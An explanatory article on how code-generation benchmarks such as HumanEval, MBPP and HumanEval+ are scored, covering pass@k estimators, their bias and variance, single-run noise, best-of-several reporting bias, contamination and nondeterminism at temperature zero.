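# Single-run scores and pass@k estimates in code-generation benchmarks

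## How HumanEval and MBPP score generated code

HumanEval and MBPP, both published in 2021, are widely used code-generation benchmarks. Both are fixed sets of programming problems, each with tests that a computer can run. A language model receives the description of a problem and writes a program for it. The program counts as correct if it passes the tests, and the model's score is the share of its programs that are correct.

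A model given the same HumanEval or MBPP problem twice will often write two different programs, and one may pass where the other fails. The score therefore depends on how many programs the tester sampled, what settings they used, and how they combined the pass/fail results.

### The problems and the tests

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code from GitHub. Each prompt contains the first line of a function, with its name and arguments, and a docstring, which is a short English description that usually includes an example or two. The model has to write the rest of the function. The prompt leaves out the tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The OpenAI team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already had solutions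 to most existing exercises, and those solutions could have been in the training data of a model trained on GitHub code. OpenAI warned on the dataset's page that the new problems, now also on GitHub, would probably end up in later training data too.

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, comes from Google's *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). The Google team paid crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge to write 974 short tasks, each with a description, a reference solution and three tests. MBPP prompts include the tests. The team set aside 10 tasks as worked examples for prompts, 374 for training, 500 for testing and 90 for validation. They also checked and edited 426 tasks by hand. Later papers use different subsets, so readers can't tell from the name "MBPP" alone which problems a score covers.

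One MBPP task asks for a function `check` that tells whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Three tests follow the description: the function must return False for 70, False for 23 and True for 73. The largest model that Austin and colleagues tried wrote a function that reverses the digits, doubles the result, subtracts one and compares the outcome with the original number. When the scoring program runs this function on 73, the reverse is 37 and 2 × 37 − 1 = 73, so it returns True. For 70, the reverse is 07, or 7, which gives 13, so it returns False. For 23, the reverse is 32, which gives 63, so it also returns False. All three results match, so the program passes. A single mismatch would have made it fail, since neither MBPP nor HumanEval gives partial credit. OpenAI's *human eval*, the scoring program for HumanEval, marks each generated program as passed, timed out or failed.

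A pass means that the program gave the right output on the inputs tested, and an incorrect program can pass all three tests. Another MBPP task is to remove the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. Every program from the best model passed, even though they all incorrectly deleted every occurrence of the character, because no test string contained more than two. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems and estimated from them that about 12% of the problems they had counted as solved would no longer count under such tests.

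Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, addressed this weakness on a larger scale. For each HumanEval problem, they had ChatGPT propose about 30 tricky inputs, altered these automatically to make roughly 1,000 more, and compared each generated program's output with that of a trusted reference solution. Their benchmark, HumanEval+, keeps the 164 problems but raises the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 (by their count) to 764.1. They also found defects in 18 of the original reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing bracket.

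HumanEval+, from the EvalPlus project, adds more tests to HumanEval. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+. The extra tests also changed the order of some models. On HumanEval, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied at 73.2%, and Phind-CodeLlama, also open, scored 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. EvalPlus later built MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests as MBPP. Its current version has 378 tasks, down from 399, because some of the original tests were wrong.

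### The chance of passing

A model's answers vary because of how it chooses each token (a word or fragment of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it chooses less likely tokens more often, so repeated answers differ more.

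A sample is one program generated for one problem. A system is the language model together with its prompt, its sampling settings and any surrounding program that retries, tests or selects answers. The definition includes the prompt because it can greatly affect the score. Austin and colleagues' largest model solved 60% of the MBPP test tasks with one choice of worked examples in the prompt, but far fewer with many other choices. A run is one pass through the whole benchmark with one scored answer per problem. The success probability of problem i, written pᵢ, is the chance that one new sample from a given system passes all of that problem's tests.

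Chen and colleagues report how likely one sample from Codex-12B, the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, is to pass each of three HumanEval problems. The probability is 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.005, or one sample in 200, for decoding text encoded by rotating each group of three characters.

If each sample independently passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of k samples passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The two right-hand columns below use this formula.

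| Problem | One sample passes | At least one of 10 passes | At least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 0.9 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | over 0.999 |
| Decode the rotated text | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Codex-12B can write a correct program for the middle problem but usually does not, so it makes little sense to call the problem solved or unsolved. The model can also solve the decoding problem, but so rarely that a single sample will almost never be correct. Such low probabilities also occur outside these three hand-picked problems. Austin and colleagues drew 80 samples for each MBPP test task and found that many of the tasks with at least one correct sample had only one or two.

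### From probabilities to pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the average success probability over all the problems in a benchmark. For a benchmark containing only the three problems above, it would be 0.36. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent samples passes, averaged over the problems, so the bottom row of the table gives pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. A high pass@k is useful to someone who can run the tests and discard the samples that fail, but pass@1 is the relevant measure for a user who gets one answer and has no tests.

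Before Codex, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) had already measured success within a budget of attempts. In *SPoC*, they translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into C++ and reported the "success rate at B", the share of programs that their method got right within B trials. The rate was about 25% for the single best translation and 44.7% with 100 trials. The method searched through combinations of candidate lines, starting with the most probable, and used the compiler's error messages to guide the search. Chen and colleagues credit this work with the pass@k metric, but in their version the k attempts are independent samples from the model, which allows a calculation like the one in the table.

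The gap between the two quantities can be wide. On HumanEval, Codex-12B reached 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

### How many samples, and which quantity

A tester chooses how many samples to draw for each problem, n, and separately chooses the k in the pass@k score to estimate from them. Discussions of code benchmarks often confuse these decisions by treating "a single run" and "pass@k" as alternatives. A tester can draw 200 samples per problem and report pass@1. The only firm restriction is that n must be at least as large as k, and OpenAI's scoring program prints no result for any k larger than n.

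A single run is the case n = 1, k = 1. It gives an unbiased estimate of pass@1, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value, but the estimate is noisy. If the three Codex problems made up a whole benchmark, its true pass@1 would be 36%. A single run could score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and given the three problems' probabilities, these scores would occur about 8%, 76%, 16% and 0.1% of the time. They average to 36% over many runs, though no single run can score 36%. With 164 problems, the possible scores are closer together and much of the luck cancels, but some noise remains. Drawing more samples per problem reduces the noise without changing the quantity being estimated.

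A published score sometimes shows whether it came from a single run or from several samples per problem (n). In a single run of HumanEval, each of the 164 problems is worth about 0.61 percentage points. GPT-4's 88.4% is 145 problems solved, with one greedy answer per problem. Codex-12B's 28.8% doesn't match any whole number of problems, since 47 would give 28.7% and 48 would give 29.3%. Chen and colleagues refer to a single sample per problem when they quote this score, and k is 1, but their stated procedure was to draw 200 samples per problem and compute every pass@k from the number that passed, c, with an unbiased formula. Both scores are called pass@1 in the literature, a name that specifies k but not n.

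For MBPP, Austin and colleagues at Google sampled 80 programs per task. They reported that 58.4% of the tasks had at least one correct program and that 16.77% of all the programs were correct. In pass@k terms, these figures are estimates of pass@80 and pass@1, respectively.

In greedy decoding, the model always takes the likeliest token, so it should write the same program every time. Each problem's pass probability pᵢ is then either 0 or 1, and a second run adds no information. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), an experiment on how prompt wording affects OpenAI models, gives the general pass@k formula but scores one greedy answer per problem, in which case the formula reduces to counting passes. Such a score is exact for the greedy system, but it may differ from the same model's pass@1 at the temperature people actually use.

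### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

The strongest models have almost no room left to improve on HumanEval. In the last results from OpenAI's *simple evals*, a public table that the company stopped updating in July 2025, o4-mini scored 97.3% on HumanEval, and 99.3% with more reasoning effort. In the same table, o3 scored only 87.4%, although it beat o4-mini on the general-knowledge test MMLU and on the science questions of GPQA. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, reports that scores on both HumanEval and MBPP reached the 95% range in 2024–2025. Its most recent data points for both benchmarks are consensus estimates, because no single published score exists for them.

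HumanEval+ scores are becoming less useful for telling models apart. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 96.40% on HumanEval+ with one call per problem and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B at 96.06%. On problems from programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which neither model can have seen in training, they scored 69.82% and 27.68%. The gap between them was about a third of a point on HumanEval+ and 42 points on the new problems. Kadam considers HumanEval+ likely contaminated, meaning that its problems have probably leaked into training data, and keeps it only as a "legacy anchor" to older work.

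*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence that HumanEval has leaked. It tested four base models, which have had no training as assistants, by giving each one some solved examples and one problem, then letting it keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which scores 100% on HumanEval, continued with other problems from the benchmark, and even reproduced a typing error in the original. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96.3% of the problems word for word with their reference solutions. MiMo-V2.5-Base, which scores 98.78%, reproduced 73.8%. The other two models reproduced less than a tenth, and no model reproduced more than 9.2% of MBPP. Drawing more samples does not correct for leakage, because a memorized solution passes every time and so raises pᵢ just as real skill would.

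Researchers still use both benchmarks, mostly where scores are well below the maximum. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters score between 34.1% and 78.0% on HumanEval+. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) includes HumanEval, EvalPlus and MBPP among its tests for research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Other researchers want a fixed and familiar test bed. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares ways of dividing work among several copies of a model, and uses HumanEval because its descriptions, grading and execution environment stay the same across conditions.

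These papers use different numbers of samples per problem (n). The multi-agent study uses one program for each problem and condition, 1,968 in total. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) studies models that refine a whole passage at once, whereas ordinary models write token by token. It uses 20 samples per problem for its main tables but five for its headline HumanEval result, a pass@1 of 7.07%. Five samples are too few to estimate pass@10 for that system. *ELF-R* (2026), which studies models of the same family, reports the mean and spread of pass@1 over sixteen runs.

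## Pass@k and its unbiased estimator

To estimate pass@k for a problem, a tester draws n samples and counts the c that pass. For k = 1 the estimate is c/n. For larger k there are several possible formulas, and the most obvious one can give two identical systems scores that are 15 points apart.

For a problem with success probability p, the true pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average of these values over its problems. Applying the formula to the average pass rate gives a different quantity, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For the three Codex-12B problems, whose average success probability is 0.36, this gives a pass@10 of 0.99 instead of the correct 0.63.

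### Three ways to estimate pass@k

The direct method is to draw exactly k samples and set the estimate to 1 if any of them passes and 0 otherwise. The method is unbiased, since its estimates average to the true pass@k over many repetitions, but any single estimate is very noisy. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the true value is 0.65 and the standard error is 48 percentage points. Chen and colleagues rejected this method for Codex because of its high variance.

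The plug-in method draws n samples, estimates p as c/n, and substitutes that into the definition to get 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This estimator uses every sample, but it is biased.

Chen and colleagues instead used a formula that counts subsets:

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose them from the n − c that failed. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the share of all k-sample subsets that contain no passing program. Papers usually call the formula "the unbiased estimator", but the direct method is also unbiased, so "subset formula" is a clearer name.

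Suppose 3 of 10 samples pass and the tester wants pass@5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five samples, C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures. The subset formula gives 1 − 21/252 = 0.917, while the plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832.

Both formulas can be read as drawing five programs from the pool of ten, the subset formula without replacement and the plug-in formula with replacement. About 70% of draws with replacement contain at least one program twice. A repeated program adds no new chance of passing, so the plug-in formula tends to underestimate pass@5.

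The subset formula's estimate of 0.917 is not necessarily closer to the truth in this example. If p were exactly 0.3, the true pass@5 would be 0.832, which is what the plug-in formula gives. But a system with p = 0.3 will sometimes pass once in 10 attempts and sometimes six times, and an unbiased formula must average to the true value over all possible counts. When p = 0.3, the subset formula averages 0.832, while the plug-in formula averages 0.76.

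### Computing the formula

With n = 200 and k = 100, as in the Codex experiments, C(n, k) has 59 digits. Computing such numbers and then dividing them can cause numerical errors, so Chen and colleagues published a short script that multiplies simple fractions instead. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, prints a version of it. In ordinary notation it computes

1 − (1 − k/n) × (1 − k/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(n − c + 1))

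The product has one factor for each passing sample. If k samples are chosen at random out of n, the first passing sample is left out with probability 1 − k/n. Given that it was left out, the k samples come from the other n − 1, so the next passing sample is left out with probability 1 − k/(n − 1). The product of all c factors is the probability that the chosen group contains no passing samples. For 3 passes out of 10 and k = 5, the product is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12, or 0.083, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 0.083 = 0.917, as before.

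When k = 1, the factors are (n − 1)/n, (n − 2)/(n − 1) and so on, down to (n − c)/(n − c + 1). Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving (n − c)/n, so the estimate is 1 − (n − c)/n = c/n, the ordinary pass rate. When k = n, there is only one subset, so the subset formula gives the same estimate as the direct method, which is 1 if any sample passed and 0 otherwise.

### Why the subset formula is unbiased

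The shortest proof comes from *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about training models to do well on pass@k. If we choose k of the n samples at random, without looking at which ones passed, we get k independent samples from the system, because all n are independent. The probability that at least one of these k samples passes is, by definition, pass@k.

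The estimator repeats this for every subset of size k and averages the results. Each subset contributes a 1 or a 0 whose expected value is pass@k, so the average has the same expected value. This holds even though the subsets overlap and are not independent, because the expected value of an average does not depend on independence. Of the C(n, k) subsets, C(n − c, k) contribute a 0 and the rest contribute a 1, so the average is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which is the subset formula.

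Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The number of passes c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is a sum over the possible values of c. The binomial coefficients in each term combine into C(n − k, c), and a factor of (1 − p)^k comes out of the sum. The remaining terms are the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which add up to 1. The expected value is therefore (1 − p)^k, the probability that k samples all fail.

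Both proofs assume that the tester fixed n in advance. If the tester stops sampling as soon as one program passes, the last sample is always a pass, so the results are no longer a fair selection. With p = 0.1 and no limit on the number of attempts, c/n would then average 0.26 instead of 0.1. Stopping early is harmless only when k equals the planned n, because one pass already determines the direct method's result.

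### How the plug-in formula distorts comparisons

The plug-in formula underestimates pass@k on average because the curve 1 − (1 − x)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so observing too low a pass rate lowers the estimate by more than observing one that is too high by the same amount raises it. If k = 10 and the true p is 0.1, pass@10 is 0.65. A tester who observes a pass rate of 0 gets an estimate of 0, while one who observes 0.2 gets 0.89. The two pass rates average to the correct 0.1, but the two estimates average to only 0.45.

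The second derivative of the curve is −k(k − 1)(1 − x)^(k−2), which is negative for any k of 2 or more and any x below 1, so the curve is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The plug-in formula is therefore too low on average whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, and for large n it is roughly k(k − 1)p(1 − p)^(k−1)/(2n).

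That dependence on n makes the plug-in formula unreliable for comparisons. Suppose two groups test the same system on a benchmark where every problem has p = 0.1, and both report pass@10. The true value is 65%. With the plug-in formula, a group that draws 10 samples per problem will get about 49% on average, and a group that draws 200 will get about 64%. The 15-point difference comes entirely from n. With the subset formula, both groups would average 65%.

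Chen and colleagues compared the two formulas and found that the gap "doesn't fully close even when n > 5k" and that results can appear to improve just because the tester drew more samples. In the example above, 5k is 50 samples, and at that size the plug-in formula still gives an estimate 3.4 points too low.

On a single problem, the plug-in formula can be more accurate than the subset formula. Chen and colleagues note that the subset formula may have slightly more variance when n is small. With p = 0.1 and n = k = 10, the root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and noise, is 41 points for the plug-in estimate and 48 for the subset estimate. Benchmarks, however, average over many problems, which reduces noise but not bias. Over 164 such problems, the noise falls to 2.9 points for the plug-in estimate and 3.7 for the subset estimate, but the plug-in estimate's bias stays at 16 points.

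### Why n cannot be smaller than k

OpenAI's scoring program requires n to be at least k because no formula gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k when n is smaller.

With one sample per problem, any estimator of pass@2 consists of two values, a if the sample passes and b if it fails. If p is the probability that a sample passes, the estimator's expected value is ap + b(1 − p), which is a straight line in p. The true pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², a curve that a line can meet at no more than two values of p. Therefore, no choice of a and b is unbiased for every p.

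The same argument works for any n. A sequence of n attempts with c passes has probability p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), a polynomial in p of degree n. An estimator assigns a value to each sequence, so its expected value is a weighted sum of these polynomials and has degree at most n. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree exactly k. Two polynomials that agree for every p between 0 and 1 must be the same polynomial, so an unbiased estimate requires n to be at least k. Walder and Karkhanis derive this from a 1950 theorem by Andrei Kolmogorov, which also establishes that every polynomial of degree n or less has an unbiased estimator.

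The plug-in formula gives an estimate even when k is larger than n, but that estimate can be almost meaningless. Codex-12B solves the decoding problem with probability p = 0.005 per sample, so its true pass@100 is 0.39. With 10 samples, all ten fail about 95% of the time, and the plug-in estimate is then 0. In nearly all the remaining cases, one sample passes and the estimate is above 0.999. The plug-in estimate therefore averages about 0.05.

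### How noisy the estimate is

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. The estimate is an average over all subsets of k samples, so its variance is the average covariance between pairs of terms. Two subsets with no samples in common are independent, so their covariance is zero. Two subsets with r samples in common contain 2k − r different samples between them, so the probability that both consist entirely of failures is (1 − p)^(2k−r). Their covariance is this probability minus (1 − p)^(2k), the value it would have if the subsets were independent.

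Milletarì and Kundu obtain the exact variance by weighting each of these differences by the probability that two randomly chosen subsets share r samples:

variance = sum over r from 1 to k of [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

They write this formula first for pass^k, the probability that all k samples pass, and obtain the pass@k version by exchanging passes and failures.

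When n is much larger than k², two random subsets rarely share more than one sample, and they share exactly one with probability of about k²/n. Only the r = 1 term then matters. Its second bracket is (1 − p)^(2k−1) − (1 − p)^(2k), which simplifies to p(1 − p)^(2k−1). So for large n

variance ≈ k² p (1 − p)^(2k−1) / n

Walder and Karkhanis reach the same result by recognizing that the subset formula is a U-statistic, an average of a function over all subsets of a given size. Hoeffding worked out the large-sample behavior of U-statistics in 1948, and his theorem gives the variance directly.

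A third derivation of the formula uses the slope of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is k(1 − p)^(k−1). A small change in p changes pass@k by that change times the slope. The observed pass rate c/n has variance p(1 − p)/n, and multiplying this variance by the square of the slope gives the formula above. The random error in pass@k is therefore the random error in the pass rate, magnified or reduced by the slope.

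For p = 0.1 and k = 10, the standard error falls from 48 points with 10 samples to 8.3 points with 200. Part of the improvement comes from using every subset of ten. Splitting the 200 samples into 20 separate groups of ten and averaging the direct method's results would also give an unbiased estimate, but with a standard error of 10.7 points.

In practice nobody knows p, so testers have to estimate the standard error by putting c/n into the variance formula. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this fails when c is 0 or n, because the estimated error is then zero. For the decoding problem, there is a 37% chance that all 200 samples fail. A tester would then report a pass@100 of 0 with no uncertainty, although the true value is 0.39.

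### Is pass@k steadier than pass@1?

In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) recommend pass@k as a way to reduce noise when tracking a model's progress during pretraining, because benchmark scores jump up and down from one saved version (checkpoint) to the next. They propose using it instead of the usual single answer per problem and describe it as a "robust, low-variance" estimate.

For a hard problem with p = 0.01 and 200 samples, the variance formula shows that pass@10 is no steadier than pass@1. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points for pass@1 and 6.4 for pass@10. Both estimates come from the same 200 programs, but pass@10 is about nine times as noisy because the curve of pass@10 against p has a slope of 9.1 at p = 0.01. The true pass@10 is also about ten times as large as the true pass@1 (9.6% against 1%), so the two estimates are about equally precise relative to the size of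 the score.

Wang and colleagues derive the same large-n variance, but they compare pass@k estimated from n samples with the result of a single sample. In the example above, estimating pass@10 from 200 samples reduces the variance by a factor of 2.4 relative to a single sample, while estimating pass@1 from 200 samples reduces it by a factor of 200. The reduction comes from the larger n, and on this problem raising k from 1 to 10 offsets most of it.

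On easier problems a larger k does reduce noise. At p = 0.5, again with 200 samples, the standard error is 3.5 points for pass@1 and less than 0.1 for pass@10. The reason is that pass@10 is then 99.9% and has almost no room to vary. For large n, pass@10 is noisier than pass@1 when p is below about 0.23 and less noisy when p is above it. The three Codex problems, with standard errors calculated from the exact formula, show both effects:

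| Success probability | Standard error of pass@1 (points, n = 200) | Of pass@10 | Of pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 0.17 | 2.7 | 5.1 | under 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 32.3 |
| Average of the three problems | 1.1 | 2.3 | 10.8 |

For most values of k, nearly all the noise in a pass@k score comes from problems that the system rarely solves, and almost none comes from problems that it almost always solves.

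Wang and colleagues drew 16 samples per problem from a series of checkpoints and used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the order of the scores matched the order of training. The correlation is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and about 0 if the order is random. On HumanEval it was 0.424 with one greedy answer per problem, 0.514 with pass@1 and 0.578 with pass@16. On MBPP the figures were 0.608, 0.724 and 0.809.

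More than half of each improvement came from replacing one greedy answer with pass@1 over 16 samples, which does not change k. The further gain from pass@1 to pass@16 is a real effect of k, but lower noise is only one possible cause. Pass@16 gives more weight to hard problems, so it will rise more clearly if a model in training is improving mainly on those. The gain was also uneven. On MBPP the correlation dropped to 0.673 at k = 4 before rising again. In a separate test on models of three sizes, switching from the original protocol to pass@16 raised the correlation on HumanEval for two models and left it almost unchanged for the third. On MBPP the correlation rose for two models and fell for one.

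Their best evidence for pass@k is that it predicted how models would rank after further training better than greedy answers did. They trained 12 small models in slightly different ways, ranked them, gave them all the same further training and ranked them again. With greedy answers, half of all pairs of models changed order between the two rankings, which is no better than chance. With pass@16, 23% did, and at a fixed 16 samples the share fell steadily as k increased. This may be a good reason to look at pass@k early in training, since two systems can rank differently at different k and the ranking at a higher k may be more useful. But pass@k and the greedy score are different quantities, and the experiment provides little evidence about which one a tester can measure more precisely.

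With n = k = 16, as in these experiments, the pass@k estimate can be noisier on hard problems than the score from a single run. For a problem with p = 0.01, the standard error is 10 points for one sample, 36 points for pass@16 from 16 samples, and 2.5 points for pass@1 from the same 16 samples.

### How many samples are enough

For a given k, the large-n variance of the pass@k estimate is highest when p is 1/(2k), which is 5% for pass@10 and 0.5% for pass@100. The variance there is about 0.18 × k/n, so multiplying k by ten requires about ten times as many samples to keep the same worst-case error.

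Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated these worst cases for HumanEval and MBPP in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, which compares methods of generating text from two diffusion language models, WeDLM and LLaDA. They drew 128 samples per problem from WeDLM to estimate pass@k for k up to 32, and 32 samples per problem from LLaDA for k up to 16. For each setting, they found the p that makes the subset formula noisiest, assumed every problem in the benchmark has this p, and computed a 95% margin of error.

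For MBPP, with 974 problems, the margin is ±1.4 points for n = 128 and k = 32, and ±2.0 points for n = 32 and k = 16. The corresponding margins for HumanEval are ±3.4 and ±5.0 points. If n were equal to k, the margins would be ±3.1 points for MBPP and ±7.7 for HumanEval. The real error is smaller than this, since no system has the worst possible p on every problem. Fang and colleagues conclude that drawing two to four times k samples per problem gives a stable enough estimate.

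The MBPP margins may be somewhat too narrow for Fang and colleagues' experiments. They scored programs with EvalPlus, whose current MBPP+ has 378 problems. With that many problems, the margins would be about ±2.2 and ±3.3 points. The calculation also covers only the randomness of the samples, not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

Whether two to four times k is enough depends on the size of the difference a tester wants to detect. On HumanEval with LLaDA, Fang and colleagues' new method had a pass@k of 69.5%, and the best of the existing methods had 67.0%. This difference of 2.5 points is half the worst-case margin on either score. For a worst-case margin of ±1 point on HumanEval, n would have to be more than 40 times k, or over 400 samples per problem for pass@10.

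## Why a single run can mislead when systems differ in variance

A system's single-run scores average to its pass@1 over many runs, but two systems with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in how far a single score is likely to fall from that average.

### How much a single-run score varies

A problem with success probability p adds 1 to the count of solved problems with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The variance of that contribution is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the system always or never solves the problem. If the samples for different problems are independent, these variances add up to the variance of the count. The score is the count divided by N, the number of problems in the benchmark, and this division also divides the standard deviation by N, so

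standard deviation of a single-run score = (1/N) × √(sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Pass@1 alone doesn't determine the standard deviation. Let p̄ be pass@1 and V be the variance of the success probabilities across the benchmark's problems. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p̄(1 − p̄) − V, so the standard deviation is also √((p̄(1 − p̄) − V)/N). For a given pass@1, it is largest when every problem has the same success probability (V = 0), and it is zero when the system solves some problems every time and the others never. On a benchmark of 164 problems, a system with a pass@1 of 60% can have a standard deviation anywhere from almost nothing to 3.8 points.

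Real systems with similar scores can also differ in variance. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.1%. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) was 0.042 for Claude and 0.087 for Gemini, so the standard deviation of a single run is about 2.1 and 3.0 points, respectively. Both are well below the maximum of 5.0 points for scores near 54%, because most problems gave the same result every time. On average across the 16 models, all five runs gave the same result on 79.7% of the problems.

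### A steady system against a variable one

Suppose a steady system always solves the same 102 of HumanEval's 164 problems and never solves the other 62, so every run scores 62.2%. A variable system solves each problem with probability 0.6. Its pass@1 is 60%, which is 2.2 points lower, but its single-run scores have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/164), or 3.8 points.

If a tester runs each system once, the variable system wins when it solves at least 103 problems. It solves 98.4 on average with a standard deviation of 6.3, so this happens about 26% of the time. Another 5% of comparisons are ties, and the steady system wins the remaining 69%.

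Variance helps the variable system here only because that system is weaker. If its pass@1 were 2.2 points above the steady system's instead of 2.2 points below, it would lose about one comparison in four.

The single-run score is still unbiased, so over many repetitions the average difference between the two systems would be the correct 2.2 points. But one run gives no indication of its own error. When the variable system happens to solve exactly 102 problems, its results are a list of 102 passes and 62 failures, just like the steady system's. With one sample per problem, nobody can tell a problem the system always solves from one it solved by luck. The formula does give an upper limit on the standard deviation, since V cannot be negative. For a score of 62.2% on 164 problems, that limit is 3.8 points. Finding where the standard deviation lies between zero and that limit takes at least two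 samples per problem.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Publishing the highest score from several runs biases the result upward. The expected maximum of five draws from a normal distribution is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For the variable system that is about 4.4 points, so its reported score would average 64.4%. The steady system gains nothing because all of its runs score the same.

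| Runs of the variable system | Average of the best score | Chance that the best score beats 62.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 26% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 45% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 64.4% | 77% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 95% |

If the worse system's developers report the better of two runs, the steady system's lead disappears on average. If they report the best of five, the worse system wins about three comparisons in four. If they instead report the mean of those five runs, which takes the same amount of computing, it wins only 9% of the time.

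For a given number of runs, reporting the best score introduces an upward bias proportional to the standard deviation of a system's scores. A table of best-of-five scores therefore favors variable systems over steady ones, even if every developer follows the same rule. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many runs each developer made and how much each system's scores vary.

The same effect occurs when developers choose among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head matches. In its simulations, a company that privately tests several variants and publishes only the best one gets an inflated rating, and the inflation grows with the number of variants.

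A leaderboard can also produce this bias without selective reporting, since the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks. Two of the 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%, a score the paper estimates was inflated by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The estimate includes luck in which tasks the benchmark contains as well as in which answers the models happened to give.

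### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Even at temperature 0, the same request can produce different programs. Greedy decoding should in principle produce the same program every time, which would make the standard deviation zero.

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent GPT-3.5 the same prompt five times for each of 829 problems from HumanEval and two harder benchmarks, APPS and CodeContests. They ran the five programs on each problem's tests and compared the outputs. The table gives the share of problems for which no test produced the same output from all five programs.

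| Benchmark | Problems | Temperature 1 (the default) | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.56% | 18.29% |

Lowering the temperature helped, but 30 HumanEval problems still had no test on which the five programs agreed. These percentages overstate the effect on a benchmark score, because five programs can give different outputs and all be wrong. On CodeContests at temperature 0, the best of the five programs passed a share of tests that was, on average, only 11 percentage points higher than the worst program's. Ouyang and colleagues read 76 papers on code generation with language models and found that only 21.1% took such variation into account.

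They left the cause open, listing several theories. Two years later, Horace He gave a detailed explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), starting with how computers round numbers. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary Python, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1 when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

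A language model computes the probability of each token from an enormous number of such sums. The order of addition changes because a server groups requests from different users into batches, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so someone else's request can alter the last digits of a calculation. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that is enough to change which one comes first, and the two answers can diverge from there. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. He showed that this is not what happens when a model generates text. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results each time.

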